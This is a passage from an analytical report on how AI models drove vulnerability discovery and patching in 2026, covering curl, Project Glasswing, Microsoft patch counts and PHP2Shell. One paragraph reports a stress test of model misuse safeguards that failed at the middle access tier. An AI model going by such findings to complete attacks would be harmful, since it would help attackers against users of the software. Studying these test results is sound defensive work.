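But maintainers have to agree before they know how many reports will come, and one maintainer's application can make work for the whole team. Pausing the service stops the next bundle, but the team still has to read the current one, since any report in it could describe a real vulnerability. Declining is difficult too. Anthropic may already have candidate vulnerabilities for the project, and without enough reviewers it may take a long time to confirm and report them, so maintainers can either check the findings themselves or wait.

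Consent therefore makes it fair for Anthropic to send the reports, but it doesn't settle who should check them. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, though in curl's case they might not have helped much. A reviewer who checked only whether each bug was real would have removed four of the 45 reports. Most of the extra work came from bugs that were real but trivial, and a reviewer would have needed to know curl's standards to filter those out.

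A severity threshold would have saved more time. If curl had received only findings rated medium or higher, it would have assessed one report instead of 45. It would have missed four low-severity vulnerabilities and 40 other reports, 36 of which described real bugs. That may be a reasonable trade for an overloaded team. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

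### What the Defender Advantage Fund pays for

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund in August. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, the fund gives Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. These organisations can use the credits to patch existing vulnerabilities, build scanning and patching processes that other projects can reuse, or develop protections against whole classes of attack. Infobae reports that the fund also keeps OSS Scanner free for maintainers.

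Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so at the same price the $35 million in credits would cover at least 1,750 searches of that size. But credits can't pay for the kind of work curl's maintainers did in assessing reports and rewriting fixes, so a grant recipient has to find other money to pay people for it.

Protection against whole classes of attack could save maintainers more work, because one change can make many undiscovered flaws harder to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, someone who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. OpenSSH's developers fixed this in version 10.6, which makes any undiscovered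 flaw in those lines harder to attack.

Anthropic plans to add this kind of check to OSS Scanner. The study produced nearly 500 findings in 25 projects, about 20 per project, so maintainers who join may have more reports to read at first and fewer later.

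## October to December 2026: the later counts and the flow of patches

In the May report, Anthropic said it would release models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public only once it had strong enough safeguards against misuse. On 2 June, it said it did not yet have such safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. Instead it invited about 150 more organisations into Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. A week later Anthropic gave the next model, Claude Mythos 5, to Glasswing partners but not to the public. It also released Claude Fable 5, and by October anyone could use version 5.1 with restrictions on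 cyber work, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic kept the Mythos models behind vetting, as promised, but the public's protection also depends on how well the restrictions on its other models work.

Anthropic published a test of those restrictions on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Todd reports the results on CyScenarioBench, the test of complete attacks, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 trials at the most restricted level but none at the middle level, where the model completed 34 of 50 attacks. At the middle level, safety depends mostly on whom Anthropic admits and how it monitors them. Todd doesn't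 mention any attempt to disguise the attacks, as a real attacker might.

### A survey of 33 organisations

Anthropic also gave its first new total for the partners since May. According to the broadcaster CNA, partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July. Anthropic's scan of open-source software had added about 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical, though CNA doesn't say who rated them.

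The partners' figure comes from a survey, and Punto Informatico reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. They had each found about 3,900 vulnerabilities on average, but a few very large companies could account for most of the total.

Neither CNA nor Todd explains what a partner had to do before it could call a vulnerability "verified". An engineer might have reproduced the flaw, or a second AI agent might have failed to disprove it. The meaning is easier to infer for Anthropic's own 5,500. By early October, reviewers had checked about 6,000 of its open-source candidates, and in September the share they judged real was 91.4%:

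6,000 × 0.914 ≈ 5,480

The 5,500 are therefore probably what Anthropic's dashboard calls true positives. The partners may have used a stricter or looser standard.

Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher because so few partners took part in the survey. Glasswing had roughly 200 members after the June expansion, if all the invited organisations joined. If the other 167 had found as many flaws on average as the 33 that answered, the total would be about six times the reported one:

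129,000 × 200 ÷ 33 ≈ 782,000

For the total to reach five times the reported figure, or 645,000, the other members would have needed to find about 3,090 flaws each, which is 79% of the survey average. That seems high, because about 150 of the 200 members joined in June and had less than two months to search before the survey period ended. Organisations with a lot to report may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Anthropic may have had better grounds for its estimate, such as records of how much each member used the models, but the survey alone doesn't justify "at least five times".

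### Comparing October with May

The partners' total seems to have grown thirteenfold since May, from 10,000 to 129,000, but the two figures count different things.

| | May report | October survey |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | high and critical only | all levels |
| Period | about one month | April to July |
| Organisations | about 50 partners | 33 that supplied data |
| Description of the flaws | "found" | "verified" |
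| Models | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, then also Mythos 5 |

It is fairer to compare the 10,000 with the 33,000 serious flaws in the October figures, though sources disagree about who found them. Punto Informatico takes the 33,000 from the combined total, which includes Anthropic's own scan, while Todd attributes them all to the partners. The partners reported about 10,000 serious flaws after one month, so 33,000 after four months would suggest a fairly steady pace. But fewer organisations contributed to the later figure, and the words "so far" imply that some flaws were still waiting for a rating.

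Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 patches. Fewer than half of the organisations in the survey, at most 16, said how many flaws they had patched, so dividing the patches by all 135,000 or so vulnerabilities gives too low a share, about 7%. If those 16 found an average number of flaws, their total would be about 62,500, and the patches would cover about 15% of it. The partners own most of the code they were searching, so they could fix it without waiting for a volunteer. The survey therefore somewhat supports Anthropic's warning that repairs were falling behind, though the missing answers make the estimate very uncertain.

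### More than a thousand fixes a month

Public records show the increase in repairs more clearly. In *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, Krebs (2026) counted 1,093 fixes in Microsoft's 10 November release and more than 5,100 so far that year. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged around 100 fixes a month.

KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by a small IT company, covers every flaw that Microsoft published under its own CVE numbers up to 30 November. The company's total of 5,552 is higher than Krebs's, probably because it includes flaws published between the monthly releases. Grouping its monthly figures shows when the increase came:

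| Microsoft's own flaws | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published January to June | 580 | 845 |
| Published July to November | 598 | 4,707 |
| Marked as exploited, January to June | 19 | 13 |
| Marked as exploited, July to November | 4 | 8 |

Google fixed 213 vulnerabilities in a Chrome release on 3 November, and Mozilla fixed almost 100 in Firefox 160 a week later. Mozilla had begun releasing a new version of Firefox every two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). In the summer, versions 153 and 154 had come out four weeks apart. The faster schedule could shorten the delay that Xiao and colleagues had measured between a fix's appearance in Firefox's public source code and its release to users.

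Microsoft, Google and Mozilla could clearly write far more patches than before. The totals don't show whether they were keeping up with the flaws being found, because the companies didn't say how many known flaws were still unpatched.

A tenfold increase in fixes also doesn't mean ten times as much work for customers. KBY Technologies points out that one Windows update installs all the month's Windows fixes, however many there are. The extra work comes from products that companies update separately, such as Microsoft's SharePoint and Exchange servers, where someone has to decide which to patch first. Help Net Security's figures fit this. Reported CVEs were 114% higher than in all of 2025, but the number of patches in the software company Ivanti's catalogue had risen by only 22%.

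Customers still have to test each update. Microsoft 365 failed for about 80% of its customers on 12 and 13 November, and Hendrix and Faler had blamed this outage, among others, on rushed patching. Help Net Security reports that a bug from a July software update caused the outage, and that the bug appeared only under a heavier load than in the original tests. The article doesn't say whether the July update was a security patch. If it was, the problem was unrealistic tests, and waiting longer to install the update might not have exposed the bug.

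### Exploited flaws rose much less

About 95,000 vulnerabilities had received CVE numbers by 10 November, while CISA had added only 217 to its catalogue of exploited flaws that year. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, whom Krebs quotes, recommended that security teams focus on that small group and patch the rest at the normal pace.

The share of the year's new flaws that attackers used can't be calculated by dividing 217 by 95,000, which gives 0.23%. CISA also adds older flaws to its catalogue when it learns of attacks on them, and the catalogue leaves out many exploited flaws that are on VulnCheck's broader list.

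Microsoft's figures support the same conclusion. The company marked 21 of its flaws as exploited in the first eleven months of 2026 and 23 in the same months of 2025, although it published almost five times as many flaws in 2026. CISA's additions for Microsoft products rose only from 38 to 41. From July to November, however, the number of flaws Microsoft marked as exploited rose from four to eight. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and attackers had had less than three weeks to use the flaws in the November release.

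*Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports that only one flaw in the release was already under attack. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, warned in the article that this meant fewer attacks on secret flaws, not fewer attacks overall. His reason was that AI is "better at reversing patches" than at finding and exploiting bugs in software whose source code is secret. If he is right, more attacks will begin after a patch comes out, and a count made on the day of the release will miss them.

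VulnCheck's median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known attack covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) wrongly says that half of all flaws are exploited within that time. Attackers had used about 23% of the known exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure, so even an immediate patch would have come too late to prevent the first attack.

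Help Net Security also reports that "exploits are up 70%" compared with 2025, which seems to contradict the flatter figures. It doesn't say whether "exploits" means attacks, attacked flaws or published exploit code. Exploit code could easily have become more common without a similar rise in attacks, since AI models can now write it from a patch.

The two exploited flaws that VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic's 442 CVEs don't change this conclusion. Aviv Nahum of the security company Above Security told Todd that attackers choose bugs they can reach and profit from, so if the number of known flaws suddenly rises, most of the new ones may be of little use to them. A flaw in software that runs almost everywhere is more likely to be useful.

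### PHP2Shell: when the fix has to pass through other companies

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using models from OpenAI and Google.

A website's owner could install the new version of PHP directly. But manufacturers also build PHP into firewalls and other network equipment, often to run the pages where administrators change settings. A firewall's owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer to add the new PHP to its software, test it and release an update.

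The security company Eclypsium measured this delay in a November report that TecnoAndroid summarises. On 20 November, 30 days after PHP's fix, affected products from Fortinet, Juniper, Lenovo, HPE, Netgear, HP and Siemens still had partial fixes or none. On 19 November, PHP's developers had published 18 more security advisories, which gave the same manufacturers more to check.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers. Eclypsium reported in November that attackers had combined the PHP flaws with other weaknesses to take complete control of firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. Check Point also reported attacks that installed data-wiping malware on servers running VMware's ESXi software.

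This is the clearest case so far of what Anthropic had warned about. Researchers used AI to find serious flaws and the project fixed them, but attackers exploited them while many users were still waiting for the fix. The case doesn't show that AI made matters worse overall, because attackers might have found the flaws themselves and exploited them in secret for much longer.

Eclypsium's wider figures suggest that PHP2Shell wasn't unusual. Between 15 October and 19 November, 23 manufacturers published 373 advisories. Of these, 38 covered flaws listed in CISA's catalogue, and 33 of those 38 involved third-party components, mainly PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH. One PHP flaw can lead to advisories from a dozen manufacturers, so these figures overstate the number of separate flaws in shared components. They still give a fair idea of how much repair work those components caused.

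The delay also matters for Anthropic's new disclosure policy, under which it plans to publish full technical details about 30 days after a patch, starting in January. If Anthropic had found PHP2Shell and followed that schedule, it would have published the details while seven manufacturers were still working on repairs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor when software is hard to deploy. For a component like PHP, Anthropic would also have to consider companies that never received its report.

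### Different researchers, same flaw

Keeping a flaw private for longer protects users only if nobody else finds it. OpenSSH's developers wrote in November that AI tools had identified several security bugs that different researchers then found independently. They concluded that they should release fixes more often instead of saving them for a larger release (quoted in Hackaday, 2026).

The Linux kernel's developers had noticed the same thing in the spring, and Anthropic gave rediscovery as one reason for its shorter deadlines. None of them published a rate, so it's unknown how long a typical flaw now stays secret. Researchers also learn of a second discovery only when the other finder reports it, which an attacker wouldn't do.

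Rediscovery can be good news for defenders, because it gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the second team found half of what the first had found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws:

100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200

If only five are the same, the estimate is 2,000. The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but similar AI models probably find the same easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. A high rate of rediscovery could therefore mean that a program has few undiscovered flaws left, or only that people are using similar tools.

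### How much is due to Mythos Preview

Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase in its fixes, but said in May that no single model was behind the trend. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* nevertheless attributed the larger releases to bugs found through Mythos Preview.

The timing doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed. Microsoft had access to it by April, but its monthly total jumped only in July, from 220 to 662. Preparing and testing patches takes time, so some of the July fixes may have come from searches in the spring. But by July Microsoft could also use Mythos 5 and its own scanning system, which was built on several models. Google also had both Mythos Preview and its own models, so the Chrome totals don't show how much each contributed either.

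CVE records can't supply the missing answer. The 33 organisations in Anthropic's survey reported more vulnerabilities in four months than had been recorded as CVEs worldwide by November, so most of their findings must have no CVE number of their own. Some are probably in cloud services or internal software, which companies can fix without a public notice, and others may still be unpatched. The CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic include only findings with a public credit.

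Some results can be credited to Mythos Preview. Mozilla counted 271 fixes in Firefox 150 from its searches with the model, and Anthropic has confirmed that the model found the FreeBSD flaw. The first 10,000 serious flaws the partners found also came before Mythos 5, although Anthropic's report doesn't show how many of them other tools would have found.

The survey's count of 129,000 can be credited to the Mythos models as a group but not to Mythos Preview alone, because partners began using Mythos 5 in June. AI tools in general, and the people and money that companies put into using them, better explain the doubling of CVEs and Microsoft's record releases. Models outside Glasswing found PHP2Shell, so Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not have delayed its discovery.
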